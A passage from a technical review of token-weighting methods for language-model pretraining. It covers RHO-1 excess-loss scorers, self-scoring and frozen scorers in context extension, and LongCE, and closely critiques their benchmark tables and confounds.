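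Lin and colleagues made each scorer by training a second copy of the same base model for three epochs on mathematical text they had selected. GPT models wrote some of this text, and some came from human-curated collections. At the start of the main run, the scorer and the trained model therefore differed only because of this extra training.

Both models were tested on nine mathematics benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. TinyLlama averaged 13.4 percent before any extra training, 21.6 percent after ordinary training and 38.1 percent after selective training. Mistral's averages were 52.0, 55.8 and 66.2 percent. On two of the benchmarks, TinyLlama with selective training reached the final accuracy of ordinary training using about a tenth of the tokens. A longer selective run, with several passes through the corpus, raised TinyLlama's average to 40.9 percent, but there is no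 ordinary run of the same length to compare it with.

Lin and colleagues also compare their Mistral model with DeepSeekMath 7B, which trained on 500 billion tokens and averaged 68.4. Their model matched it with 3 percent of the tokens, but the two models started from different bases, and the 3 percent leaves out the curated text used to train the scorer. The uniform baseline is therefore the better comparison. The gap of 10 to 16 points over that baseline is far too large to be noise in the tests, even without repeat runs.

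### The run with a small scorer

In the appendix run, TinyLlama scored tokens for Llama-2-7B, which has more than six times as many parameters. Llama-2-7B processed 15 billion tokens of the same corpus and, as in the Mistral run, trained on 70 percent of them. The table shows its results on each test, next to the gains from the runs in which the scorer and the trained model were the same size.

| Test | TinyLlama, gain with equal-size scorer | Mistral 7B, gain with equal-size scorer | Llama-2-7B, ordinary training | Llama-2-7B, 1.1B scorer | Gain with 1.1B scorer |
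|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.4 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 29.8 | 1.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 11.6 | 8.8 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 27.5 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 5.2 |
| ASDiv (short word problems) | 24.7 | 8.0 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 0.9 |
| MAWPS (short word problems) | 32.1 | 7.8 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 7.9 | 4.8 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 0.3 |
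| MathQA (multiple choice) | 16.5 | 11.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-STEM (science exams) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 | −3.4 |
| SAT (32 questions) | 3.1 | 18.8 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 0.3 |
| Average | 16.5 | 10.4 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 0.9 |

Eight of the nine scores rose, but most of the rises are tiny. SVAMP supplies more than half of the net gain, and without it the average improvement would be about 0.4 points. The rise on MATH comes to 12 questions out of 500. (The baseline's SAT score of 43.5 isn't one that 32 questions can produce, even averaged over three checkpoints. The nearest possible score would leave the average unchanged.)

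Lin and colleagues conclude that a small scorer can still benefit a larger model. The averages point that way, but with only one run on each side, a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance. The contrast with Mistral is more striking. Mistral is about the same size as Llama-2 but gained more than ten times as much from a scorer of its own size, which suggests that most of the benefit disappears when the scorer is small.

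The runs differ in the trained model as well as in the size of the scorer, which considerably weakens that conclusion. Ordinary training raised Llama-2's average by 12 points, from 31.4 to 43.5, but raised Mistral's by less than 4. Llama-2 may have already learned from ordinary training some of what selection would have taught it. A run with a Llama-2 scorer of equal size would have settled this, but the paper doesn't include one. The paper probably uses Llama-2 because it shares TinyLlama's vocabulary. Mistral has a different vocabulary, so TinyLlama couldn't have scored tokens for it directly.

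Lin and colleagues also don't say in the appendix whether TinyLlama, the scorer, had first trained on the curated mathematical text, as the scorers in the main runs had. If it hadn't, the contrast could have as much to do with training data as with size. They don't give the length of text that each model read at once, either. Elsewhere in the paper, they use sequences of 2,048 tokens for models of TinyLlama's size and 4,096 for 7-billion-parameter models, so the scorer may have had less context than Llama-2.

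Finally, the small scorer didn't start from the same base model as the model it guided. This matters because of how excess loss works. Suppose Mistral gives a token in an algebra problem a probability of 0.1, and its copy gives 0.3 after training on the curated text. The excess loss is log 3, about 1.1, and it comes entirely from the curated text, because everything the two copies have in common cancels out. Now suppose Llama-2 gives the token 0.4 and a TinyLlama scorer trained on the curated text gives it 0.3. The excess loss is about −0.3, although the curated text may have taught TinyLlama just as much. A token in a page footer, with probabilities of 0.22 from Llama-2 and 0.20 from TinyLlama, would score about −0.1 and rank higher. (These figures are invented.)

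The same problem could affect a large scorer from an unrelated model family, since its strengths and weaknesses wouldn't cancel either. The RHO-1 runs can't separate the effect of the scorer's small size from that of its different origin.

### What the curated text contributed

The large gains have two possible sources. The scorer may help the model ignore noise, such as forum headers and garbled symbols, or it may steer the model toward text like the scorer's own training data, which in this case resembled the tests. Both would raise scores, but the second would depend on a good collection of target text and would help much less in ordinary pretraining, where there is no single target.

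The scorer's training data makes steering a serious possibility. One source Lin and colleagues cite for the synthetic part is MetaMath, a set of questions and answers that GPT models produced by rewriting and extending the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. It resembles the test questions in style and subject matter but doesn't include them. A model that learns mainly from the tokens such a scorer selects gets extra practice at solving short problems step by step. TinyLlama's gains fit this pattern. They were largest on the four sets of word problems, at 23 to 32 points, and smallest on the science exams, at 1.7 points.

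Lin and colleagues also found that selective training lowered loss on MetaMath, which was outside the training corpus, much more than ordinary training did. MetaMath is the kind of text the scorer had learned from, so this result mainly confirms that the trained model had moved toward such text, though they present it as a sign of better performance on later tasks.

To see what happens without curated text, Lin and colleagues ran experiments they call self-reference. The scorer was TinyLlama after ordinary training on OpenWebMath, the corpus the new model would then train on. Instead of using excess loss, they tested three rules for selecting tokens. The first kept tokens on which the scorer had a low loss. The second kept tokens where the scorer's entropy was low, meaning that its probabilities were concentrated on a few possible next tokens. The third kept only tokens that met both conditions.

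For these runs, the paper averages results on six of the nine tests. The next table uses the same six for every run so that the gains are comparable.

| Scorer | Trained model | Ordinary training | With selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama trained on curated text | TinyLlama | 21.5 | 44.1 | 22.6 |
| Mistral trained on curated text | Mistral 7B | 56.4 | 67.9 | 11.5 |
| TinyLlama trained on the corpus, low loss | TinyLlama | 21.5 | 23.9 | 2.4 |
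| TinyLlama trained on the corpus, low entropy | TinyLlama | 21.5 | 23.0 | 1.5 |
| TinyLlama trained on the corpus, both rules | TinyLlama | 21.5 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
| TinyLlama, curated text not mentioned | Llama-2-7B | 44.8 | 46.6 | 1.8 |

The best gain without curated text was about a seventh of the gain with it. The comparison isn't perfect, since the selection rules differ as well as the scorers, but a change of rule alone seems unlikely to account for a gap of almost 20 points. Most of TinyLlama's improvement probably came from the curated text.

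The smaller gains seem real. An appendix lists 21 combinations of rule and selection ratio, and 19 of them beat ordinary training. The median score of 23.4 (a gain of 1.9 points) is a fairer figure than the best, 24.8. However, all 21 are compared with a single baseline run, and if that run went badly, every combination would look better than it should. Dropping the tenth of tokens with the highest scorer loss gained 1.9 points, while dropping half of the tokens left the model slightly worse than ordinary training, as one would expect if a modest share of the corpus is useless and the rest is worth keeping.

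A scorer trained only on OpenWebMath also helped when TinyLlama trained on a broader collection of scientific and mathematical text that includes OpenWebMath. The average rose from 24.7 to 26.5.

In the last row of the table, Llama-2 gained 1.8 points, about what TinyLlama gained from scorers not trained on curated text and far less than either model gained from scorers trained on it. The small scorer may never have been trained on the curated text, or it may have been, but the gap in ability between the two models outweighed what it had learned. The second possibility would be worse for small scorers, because telling a worked solution from a page footer shouldn't require a very capable model.

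Fine-tuning gives another way to check how much of the advantage came from familiarity with the tests. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of each model on 69,000 worked solutions that use a code interpreter. On the six tests that appear in both this comparison and the earlier one, TinyLlama's average advantage from selective pretraining shrank from 21.2 points to 6.4, and Mistral's from 10.4 to 2.8. Evidently, a small set of suitable examples could later provide much of what selection had provided. Some of the shrinkage occurred because Mistral already scored above 93 percent on MAWPS after fine-tuning and had little room to improve. The selectively pretrained version of each model still scored higher on all six tests.

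An obvious alternative is to train the model on the curated text directly. The RHO-1 comparisons don't include a run that added the half-billion curated tokens to the corpus, or test scores for the scorers themselves. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the curated text was more useful for scoring 15 billion tokens than as training data for the model.

### General text with a curated scorer

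Lin and colleagues also tried the method outside mathematics. They trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics in a 6:3:1 ratio. The scorer was another copy of TinyLlama, trained on 1.9 billion tokens of instructions and answers from open collections such as Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5. The average score over 15 tests was 6.8 points higher than with ordinary training.

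This gain is very uneven. GSM8K rose by 28.2 points, which is more than a quarter of the total. MMLU and BoolQ, two broad tests of knowledge and reading, rose by 11.3 each. Three common-sense tests barely improved: PIQA by 0.9 points, HellaSwag by 1.4 and WinoGrande by 0.2. Collections of instructions and answers contain many school-style problems and exam questions, so the tests that improved most are again the ones that resemble the scorer's training data. The run shows that the method can work on a mixed corpus, but not that it makes a model better at language in general.

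### Rising loss on the unselected tokens

A model that trains on only some of its tokens can get worse at predicting the others, as happened in the mathematics runs. In a comparison over 4 billion tokens, selective training lowered the loss on selected tokens more than ordinary training did, but the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly.

Lin and colleagues argue that this is harmless or even useful. During a run, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rose as the loss fell on selected tokens and rose on unselected ones. They infer that the unselected tokens may hurt performance. This is weak evidence, because all three quantities changed steadily over the same run, and anything else that rose during training would have correlated with accuracy just as well. Testing whether the unselected tokens do harm would require training on them.

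The nine mathematics tests they used also wouldn't show whether a model had become worse at history or casual conversation. Lin and colleagues report no adverse effects so far, but suggest mixing in an ordinary loss on general text and code to keep the model from fitting the scorer's domain too closely. The dense weighting described earlier has a similar effect because it never reduces a token's weight to zero.

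### A rerun without curated text

In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) show more directly what excess loss does on general text when the scorer has no special training data. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 6 billion tokens of scientific papers, books, web pages, code, technical Q&A and Wikipedia. Every model read 1,024 tokens at a time. They mainly studied their own selection method, but also reran RHO-1 for comparison.

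Bal and colleagues used GPT-2 models they had already trained in the ordinary way as scorers, because training a high-quality scorer is the main bottleneck of RHO-1. Each scorer was the same size as the model it guided and was trained on the same text. The table gives average accuracy over nine general tests, and its last column shows the better of the two versions of their own method.

| Model size and data mix | Ordinary training | RHO-1 rerun | ESLM |
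|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, equal shares of each source | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| 124 million parameters, adjusted shares | 39.6 | 39.1 | 39.9 |
| 350 million parameters, equal shares of each source | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 |

Excess-loss selection made no clear difference in any of the three settings. The standard errors that Bal and colleagues list for the individual tests combine to an uncertainty of about 0.6 points for each average, so even the half-point drop in the second row could be due to chance. The rerun also took more than three times as long as ordinary training to reach the same validation loss.

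This result counts against the idea that excess loss works by finding learnable tokens. A finished model of the same size is a nearly ideal guide to what the new model can learn from this text, because no gap in ability distorts the ranking. If finding learnable tokens were enough, the rerun should have shown some benefit. Together with the self-reference runs, this result suggests that the large gains in the original study came mostly from the curated text.

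The rerun isn't a close replication, though. It used much smaller models and trained them from scratch instead of continuing from a finished model. Its corpus had already been cleaned and deduplicated, which left less noise to filter out. Bal and colleagues set their "loss threshold parameter" to 0.1. If this means the rerun dropped only 10 percent of the tokens, compared with 30 or 40 percent in the original, the filtering had less opportunity to help or harm.

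Their own method needs no scorer. It first runs each batch through the lowest few layers of the trained model and drops the sequences that look easiest. It then drops the easiest remaining tokens, judged by the trained model's own loss or entropy. Each stage drops 5 to 20 percent. The self-reference rule does nearly the opposite, dropping the tokens that are hardest for its scorer, yet both methods reportedly improve slightly on ordinary training. The hardest tokens may well be garbage on messy web pages but are more likely to be worth learning in cleaner text.

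This method raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points, a difference that could arise by chance in any single comparison. Bal and colleagues recorded each model's best score at any point in training, which tends to inflate all the figures. They consider validation loss the more reliable result. At all four sizes they tried, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, their method reached a target loss with less computation than ordinary training, by their count of operations.

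In one of their experiments, a small frozen model does help train a larger one, through distillation. A 124-million-parameter teacher supplied target probabilities for a 774-million-parameter student, and the student's own loss or entropy determined which tokens to train on. Token selection barely changed average accuracy, which was 43.0 or 43.1 percent with selection and 43.0 percent with distillation on every token. Because the small model didn't choose the tokens, we can learn little about small scorers from this result.

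### Larger models and repeat runs

Lin and colleagues' budget limited them to models of up to 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion tokens, and they caution that the gains may not carry over to much larger runs. They reason that a small model benefits from having irrelevant tokens removed because its capacity is limited, while a very large model trained on a huge corpus might learn to focus on the useful parts by itself. Their results don't settle the question. The gain shrank from 16.5 points for TinyLlama to 10.4 for Mistral, but Mistral started from a much higher score, kept a larger share of the tokens and came from a different developer.

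Qin and colleagues, who adapted token selection to fine-tuning, write that methods with a separate scorer bring "substantial improvements over full-data baselines". That is accurate for scorers that match the trained model in size and origin and were trained on curated text, but it overstates the results of the small-scorer run and the rerun on general text.

The original runs would be hard to repeat. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost, and they hadn't released their training code when the paper was published. They did release the finished mathematics models in April 2024, with a public repository of test scripts. Other researchers can use these to check the reported scores of the two main models, but the instructions cover only evaluation. Anyone repeating the Llama-2 run would have to rebuild the training procedure and decide what the small scorer should learn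 first.

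## Experiments in which the scorer reads a shorter context than the trained model

Excess loss is based on the idea that the trained model can learn from a scorer with lower loss. This idea fails when the trained model can read more of the text than the scorer can. Suppose a novel mentions a character early on and brings him back many chapters later. If the scorer's context window (the number of earlier tokens it can use) is too short to include the early mention, its loss on the name will be high, even though a model with a longer window should be able to predict it.

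The scorer can read a shorter context than the trained model during context extension, which is further training that lets a model use a longer window than it was built with. Developers usually train on short text first, because long text takes more compute, and extend the window afterwards. The original model is a convenient frozen scorer because it already exists and has the right vocabulary. Helm and colleagues compared it with self-scoring, in which the model in training supplies both losses, one with the full text and one with a shortened context.

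### Why the score drops the sign

Helm and colleagues score a token by the size of the difference between the two models:

score = |log p_short − log p_long|

Here p_long is the trained model's probability for the token given the full context, and p_short is the scorer's probability given only the recent part of that context. Without the bars, the expression is the excess loss.

The expression inside the bars is also the negative of a pointwise mutual information, the quantity behind the theory of excess loss. To see this, call the token y, the recent text r and the distant text a. The mutual information between y and a, given r, is

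log [ p(y, a | r) / ( p(y | r) · p(a | r) ) ]

Because p(y, a | r) equals p(y | a, r) · p(a | r), the factor p(a | r) cancels. That leaves

log p(y | a, r) − log p(y | r) = log p_long − log p_short

If the distant text makes a token three times as probable, the mutual information is log 3, about 1.1, and the excess loss is −1.1. A rule that keeps the tokens with the highest excess loss therefore discards long-range dependencies first. Reversing the sign would keep them, but it would discard the tokens that the scorer still predicts better than the trained model, which excess loss was designed to find. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their excess loss keeps both kinds.

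The proof treats both probabilities as coming from one distribution. That is accurate for self-scoring, but a frozen scorer and the trained model have different parameters. Adding and subtracting the trained model's loss on the shortened text gives

excess loss = (trained model's short-context loss − scorer's short-context loss) − mutual information

The bracketed term measures how far the two models differ when they read the same text. It is zero in self-scoring. With a frozen scorer, it can hide a token's dependency on distant text. For example, if the distant text lowers the trained model's loss on a token by 1, but the trained model's loss given only the short text is 1 higher than the scorer's, the score is zero.

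### The Melquíades sentence

The sentence about "Melquíades' books" comes from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, when the character returns after an absence of 10,000 tokens. The earlier mention is too far back for a model with an 8k window but within reach of one with a 32k window. The table lists the losses Helm and colleagues report for five of the tokens and shows which two each rule would keep.

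| Token | Long-context loss | Short-context loss | Excess loss | Absolute score | Kept by excess loss | Kept by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspired | 8.75 | 8.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | yes | no |
| prints | 7.82 | 8.82 | −1.00 | 1.00 | no | yes |
| one | 4.54 | 4.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | yes | no |
| Mel | 3.76 | 4.84 | −1.08 | 1.08 | no | yes |
| ades | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |

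Excess loss keeps "inspired" and "one", which both models predict badly, and discards the start of the name. The absolute score keeps "Mel" and "prints".

The absolute score, however, no longer measures how much the trained model has left to learn. Of the sentence's thirteen tokens, the punctuation mark after the name and "qu" have the third and fourth highest scores, yet their long-context losses are only 0.04 and 0.02. Extra weight on a token that the model already predicts almost perfectly has little effect, because the token's gradient is close to zero, but in a sparse scheme such tokens take places that other tokens could have filled.

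Helm and colleagues call "inspired" learnable because the short-context model predicts it better, but this is weak evidence. Both models give the word a probability of about 0.0002, and the 0.26 gap between their losses could easily come from small differences in how they rank very unlikely words.

### Extending Llama-3 from 8k to 32k tokens

To extend Llama-3 8B's context from 8,192 tokens to 32k, Helm and colleagues changed a constant in its position encoding, then trained it on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. They cut the books into about 70,000 unbroken sequences of 32k tokens. Each run took 240 steps of about 4 million tokens, or roughly a billion tokens in total, a little under half of the collection.

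The short-context losses used sequences divided into five pieces of 8k tokens that overlapped by 2k. After the first piece, the scorer had between 2k and 8k tokens of context before each token it scored. The sparse runs kept 40 percent of tokens with the frozen scorer and 20 percent with self-scoring, and the dense runs used λ = 0.75.

The main results come from three benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions with short prompts. The English part of LongBench has 16 tasks on longer documents, including question answering, summarization and code completion. RULER is synthetic and mostly involves finding facts hidden in long filler text, here at lengths from 8k to 32k.

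| Training | MMLU | LongBench | RULER, all lengths | RULER, 32k only | Average of MMLU, LongBench and RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only positions changed | 62.25 | 38.22 | 77.87 | 66.60 | 59.45 |
| Uniform baseline | 63.44 | 44.37 | 89.87 | 87.38 | 65.89 |
| Frozen scorer, sparse | 63.73 | 45.09 | 90.37 | 88.84 | 66.40 |
| Frozen scorer, dense | 63.08 | 43.89 | 90.34 | 88.23 | 65.77 |
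| Self-scoring, sparse | 60.24 | 46.48 | 90.42 | 88.69 | 65.71 |
| Self-scoring, dense | 62.92 | 45.09 | 90.07 | 87.74 | 66.02 |

The frozen scorer with sparse weights had the best average, half a point above the uniform baseline. Self-scoring with sparse weights did best on long text and worst on MMLU. In self-scoring, the same model reads both the full and the shortened context, which are identical for the first 8k tokens of a sequence. Every score there is zero, so the sparse rule never trains on the first quarter of any sequence. A frozen scorer gives those tokens usable scores because it differs from the trained model even when both read the same text. Dense self-scoring still trains on those tokens because it gives them a weight of λ.

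The RULER results are the most convincing evidence that weighting helps. All four weighted models beat the baseline at 24k and 32k, with gains of 0.4 to 1.5 points at 32k. At 8k the differences are small, and some favor the baseline. This is what one would expect if weighting trained the models to use distant text. However, all four comparisons rely on a single baseline run.

The LongBench gains come almost entirely from two of the 16 tasks, both synthetic exercises such as finding the passage that a summary describes. Sparse self-scoring raised the average on these two from 28.3 to 44.8, which accounts for 2.06 points of its 2.11-point overall gain. The frozen sparse model reached 34.5, which accounts for slightly more than its whole gain. On the other 14 tasks, both models averaged within a tenth of a point of the baseline. Helm and colleagues conclude that sparse weights specialize the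 model in retrieval.

The paper also reports results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems with short prompts, but leaves them out of the overall average. The baseline scored 58.3 and the frozen sparse model 58.2. The two dense models dropped to about 56, and sparse self-scoring fell to 53. If the average included this test, the frozen sparse model would be the only one above the baseline. These results also weaken the paper's claim that dense weighting preserves short-context ability, which the MMLU results alone seemed to support.

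A second set of runs used long documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and the variants ranked differently. Frozen dense weighting, which had been slightly below the baseline after training on books, now had the highest average over the same three benchmarks, at 66.2. Dense self-scoring averaged 66.0, frozen sparse weighting 65.6, the baseline 64.7 and sparse self-scoring 64.2. Frozen sparse weighting and dense self-scoring beat the baseline on both corpora, which is fair evidence that some weighting helps, but there is little basis for choosing one scheme over another.

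The choice of training text mattered more than the weights. Another model was trained with uniform weights on a web mixture that oversampled long documents, following an existing recipe. It averaged 63.3, 2.6 points below the model trained with uniform weights on books. Many of its training sequences were two unrelated documents joined together, and these contain few dependencies longer than 16k tokens.

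### What changes with λ, κ and the scoring rule

With self-scoring, the choice of λ and κ involves a tradeoff between long-context and short-context ability. For dense weights, long-context results peaked at λ = 0.25, while MMLU kept improving as λ rose, and the best average was at λ = 0.75. In the sparse scheme, keeping more tokens improved MMLU but hurt long-context results, and the best average was at κ = 0.2. With a frozen scorer, the sparse scheme was far less sensitive to κ, and the dense scheme had no clear best λ for long-context results. Helm and colleagues chose these settings using the same benchmarks they report in the main comparison, which slightly favours the weighted models over a baseline with nothing to tune.

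The scoring rule made a much bigger difference. The frozen sparse model was retrained with rules that gave a positive score to only some tokens, and each run kept 40 percent of tokens.

| Tokens with a positive score | MMLU | LongBench | RULER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant text helps | 59.27 | 43.79 | 85.26 | 62.77 |
| Excess loss is positive | 64.06 | 40.29 | 77.71 | 60.69 |
| Distant text at least doubles the probability, plus random tokens | 62.68 | 45.79 | 90.29 | 66.25 |
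| Scorer's probability is at least double, plus random tokens | 63.45 | 44.36 | 89.47 | 65.76 |
| Either model does better (absolute score) | 63.73 | 45.09 | 90.37 | 66.40 |

Positive excess loss, the rule that works when both models read the same text, produced the worst average. After a billion tokens of training with this rule, the model scored 77.7 on RULER, almost the same as the 77.9 that Llama-3 reached with no extra training, so the training did practically nothing to improve its retrieval from long text.

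More surprisingly, keeping only the tokens that distant text helps predict also did badly. Helm and colleagues point out that a longer context slightly lowers the loss on many tokens, so this rule fills its quota with tokens whose scores are barely above zero. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) similarly found that doubling the context made more than 40 percent of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting. Strong dependencies on distant text are far rarer. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) counts tokens that a reference model predicts well with the full text and whose loss rises by more than 2 when the model sees only about 4,000 tokens. These make up 1.42 percent of tokens in documents of about 32,000 tokens.

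The two rules with a higher threshold give roughly 85 to 95 percent of tokens a score of zero, so random tokens filled the remaining places. At least three fifths of the tokens that counted in these runs were chosen at random. Still, one of the two rules came within 0.15 points of the absolute score and did better on LongBench. A small core of strong dependencies plus a random sample of ordinary text seems to be nearly enough, and carefully ranking all the tokens in between seems to add little.

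### Self-scoring with the LongCE loss

The LongCE loss is a simpler form of self-scoring that predates the work on Llama-3. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, set each token's weight to

w = min( p_long / p_short, 5 )

Both probabilities come from the model being trained. For the losses in the Melquíades sentence, the formula gives "Mel" a weight of 2.9, "prints" 2.7 and "inspired" 0.8. LongCE keeps the sign of the difference between the two probabilities, so it gives extra weight only to tokens that distant text helps predict. A similar rule failed in the sparse runs, but LongCE leaves tokens that distant text doesn't affect at a weight of about 1, so the model keeps learning from them.

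Fang and colleagues trained models on sequences of 32k tokens and used a shortened context of about 4k. The table gives scores after 200 steps, with ordinary training listed first and LongCE second. LongEval tests how well a model retrieves one line from a long list. EABF and PI are two ways of adapting the position encoding.

| Model, training text and position method | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
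|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books, EABF | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, books, PI | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, scientific papers, EABF | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, scientific papers, EABF | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, scientific papers, EABF | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

All fifteen results favour LongCE, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison in the Llama-3 study, but the gains range from 0.4 to 22 points. The LongEval accuracies are all multiples of two, as they would be with 50 test prompts, in which case a gain of 22 points would be 11 prompts. The baselines are much weaker than the uniform Llama-3 model, whose RULER average was almost 90, so they leave far more room to improve. On six tests with ordinary prompt lengths, Llama-2-7B averaged 36.9 with either loss.

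Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, later tested LongCE on models that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Such models retrieve distant details poorly after ordinary training, but can learn to do it well when the training targets retrieval directly. They used LongCE for the last fifth of training in a 340-million-parameter model, with a full context of 4,096 tokens and a short one of at most 512. Average accuracy on six recall tests rose from 27.1 to 32.9 percent, but the loss on held-out web text rose by 0.087. They then limited the extra weight to tokens that had at least 128 tokens of short context and whose loss fell by more than 1 with the full context. With this limit, recall accuracy was 33.3 percent and the loss on web text rose by only 0.033.

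The same trade-off appears in the Llama-3 runs. On held-out books at 32k tokens, the uniform model had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), at 8.55, while the weighted models ranged from 8.70 to 9.69. Ordinary training minimizes perplexity, so weighting can be expected to raise it. Whether the increase matters depends on how much the user needs retrieval.

One independent comparison of LongCE with ordinary training, at 64k tokens, is inconclusive because its results table is inconsistent. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended Llama-3-8B's context window eightfold and lists the same LongBench-E average, 34.62, for both training methods. But the category scores for ordinary training average only about 25.5, so LongCE's gain is either 9 points or zero, depending on which figures are right. The paper's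 own method, which alters the model's input instead of its loss weights, averaged 39.31. On questions about documents, LongCE scored well below the model without this training, with 9.6 against 21.5 when the answer required several documents.

### Extending Phi-2 from 2k to 32k tokens

The frozen scorer's advantage didn't carry over to a longer extension. Helm and colleagues repeated the procedure with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and extended its 2k context window sixteenfold. They used the same λ and κ values as for Llama-3.

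| Training | MMLU | LongBench | RULER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only positions changed | 35.24 | 8.64 | 1.87 | 15.25 |
| Uniform baseline | 51.48 | 34.00 | 53.03 | 46.17 |
| Frozen scorer, sparse | 49.53 | 34.12 | 52.17 | 45.27 |
| Frozen scorer, dense | 50.19 | 34.26 | 51.81 | 45.42 |
| Self-scoring, sparse | 48.88 | 33.52 | 54.05 | 45.48 |
| Self-scoring, dense | 50.77 | 33.19 | 54.92 | 46.29 |

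Both frozen variants finished below the uniform baseline, and only dense self-scoring finished above it, by a negligible 0.12 points. Frozen sparse weighting also trailed the baseline on the two long-context benchmarks, which the paper averages separately, with 43.15 against 43.51. The paper wrongly prints its average as 43.78, which is the correct value for sparse self-scoring and was probably copied by mistake.

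The benchmarks give conflicting evidence about why the frozen scorer hurt performance. It lowered RULER scores by 0.9 to 1.2 points, while self-scoring raised them by 1.0 to 1.9. On LongBench, both frozen variants scored slightly above the baseline and both self-scoring variants scored below it. The frozen variants' largest losses were on MMLU, where most prompts are too short for distant text to matter.

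Sparse self-scoring again had the lowest MMLU score, 2.6 points below the baseline, compared with 3.2 points below for Llama-3. The opening stretch that it can't score is only 2k tokens here, a sixteenth of each sequence versus a quarter for Llama-3. If the unscored opening caused all the damage, the gap should have shrunk much more. Dropping 80 percent of the tokens probably does some harm regardless of where they are.

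### Did the scorer and the trained model drift apart?

Helm and colleagues suggest that the trained model moves too far from its frozen scorer in a sixteenfold context extension. They support this by noting that a much smaller Llama scorer with an 8k window still worked in the fourfold extension.

The gap between the two context lengths can't be the cause on its own, because the self-scoring runs on Phi-2 had the same gap and did better on RULER. The LongCE results also support this. When Fang and colleagues cut the shortened context for Llama-2-7B to between 1k and 2k tokens, 16 to 32 times shorter than the full text, the RULER score rose to 55.9, compared with 49.7 for their usual setting and 42.7 for ordinary training. The LongBench score, however, fell to 26.9, the same as with ordinary training. If a long extension harms the frozen scorer in particular, the cause must be the difference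 between its parameters and the trained model's, which is the bracketed term in the formula for excess loss.

This difference appears to have been larger for Phi-2. With uniform weights, extending the window lowered its MMLU score by 5 points, compared with 2 for Llama-3. *LongReD* (2025) attributes the decline of extended models on short text to drift away from the original model and to forgetting. But if drift had spoiled the token scores, the frozen scorer should have become worse at identifying long-range dependencies, and the damage should have been greatest on long text. Only the RULER results fit that prediction.

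Three other explanations fit the results about as well. The first is that the settings used for Llama-3 were wrong for Phi-2. This is less likely because the frozen scheme was not very sensitive to κ on Llama-3, but that is weak evidence about a different model with a different context window.

Damage to Phi-2 at the start of training could also explain the result. Changing its positions cut its MMLU score from 56.5 to 35.2 and left its RULER score at 1.9, while Llama-3 lost only 3 points on MMLU. The frozen scorer was undamaged, so early in training the two models' losses would have differed most on the tokens where Phi-2 was most damaged, regardless of what the distant text contributed. In self-scoring, the damage affects both losses and partly cancels out. Training lasted only 240 steps, so a bad start could take up a fair share of the run.

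Self-scoring should have had its own problem early in training. Lindqvist and Orvieto point out that, in their version of LongCE, a distant cue adds nothing to a token's weight until the model has learned to use it. Phi-2 could hardly use distant text when training began, yet its best RULER score came from dense self-scoring. Perhaps the model recovered quickly, or the equal share of weight that λ guarantees was enough for it to start learning.

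Chance is harder to rule out, because the paper gives only one result per variant and so doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. The tests contain thousands of questions, so the selection of questions alone would rarely produce gaps of one or two points. When the Llama-3 runs switched from books to web text, frozen dense weighting went from 0.1 points below its baseline to 1.4 above. The change of data may have caused that 1.5-point swing, but the swing is larger than either frozen variant's deficit on Phi-2.

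A first check would need no new training. Anyone with the finished models could measure the bracket directly by running each trained model and its frozen scorer on the same short pieces of text and comparing their losses token by token. If drift is the explanation, the difference should be much larger for Phi-2 than for Llama-3.

Further runs on Phi-2 could then separate the explanations:

- Use uniform weights for the first 40 steps or so and switch on the original frozen scorer afterwards. If the deficit disappears, the damage at the start was to blame.
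- Replace the scorer every 40 steps with a copy of the current model that still reads only 2k tokens. If this works and the delayed start doesn't, drift is the better explanation.
- Try several values of λ and κ.
- Extend Phi-2 only to 8k, and extend Llama-3 to 32k with a scorer that reads 2k. This would separate the length of the extension from the choice of model.

Each version, including the uniform baseline, would need at least three runs with different random seeds, because the effects are about one point.

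### Frozen scorers that read both contexts

A frozen scorer that already has a long window could avoid the drift problem. It would compute the losses on each text twice, once reading it in full and once in short pieces. The difference between the two losses would then depend only on the distant text, no matter how much the trained model had changed. The block-attention method described earlier similarly compares two readings by one frozen model. For context extension, neither the Llama-3 study nor the LongCE study trained a model with token weights computed this way.

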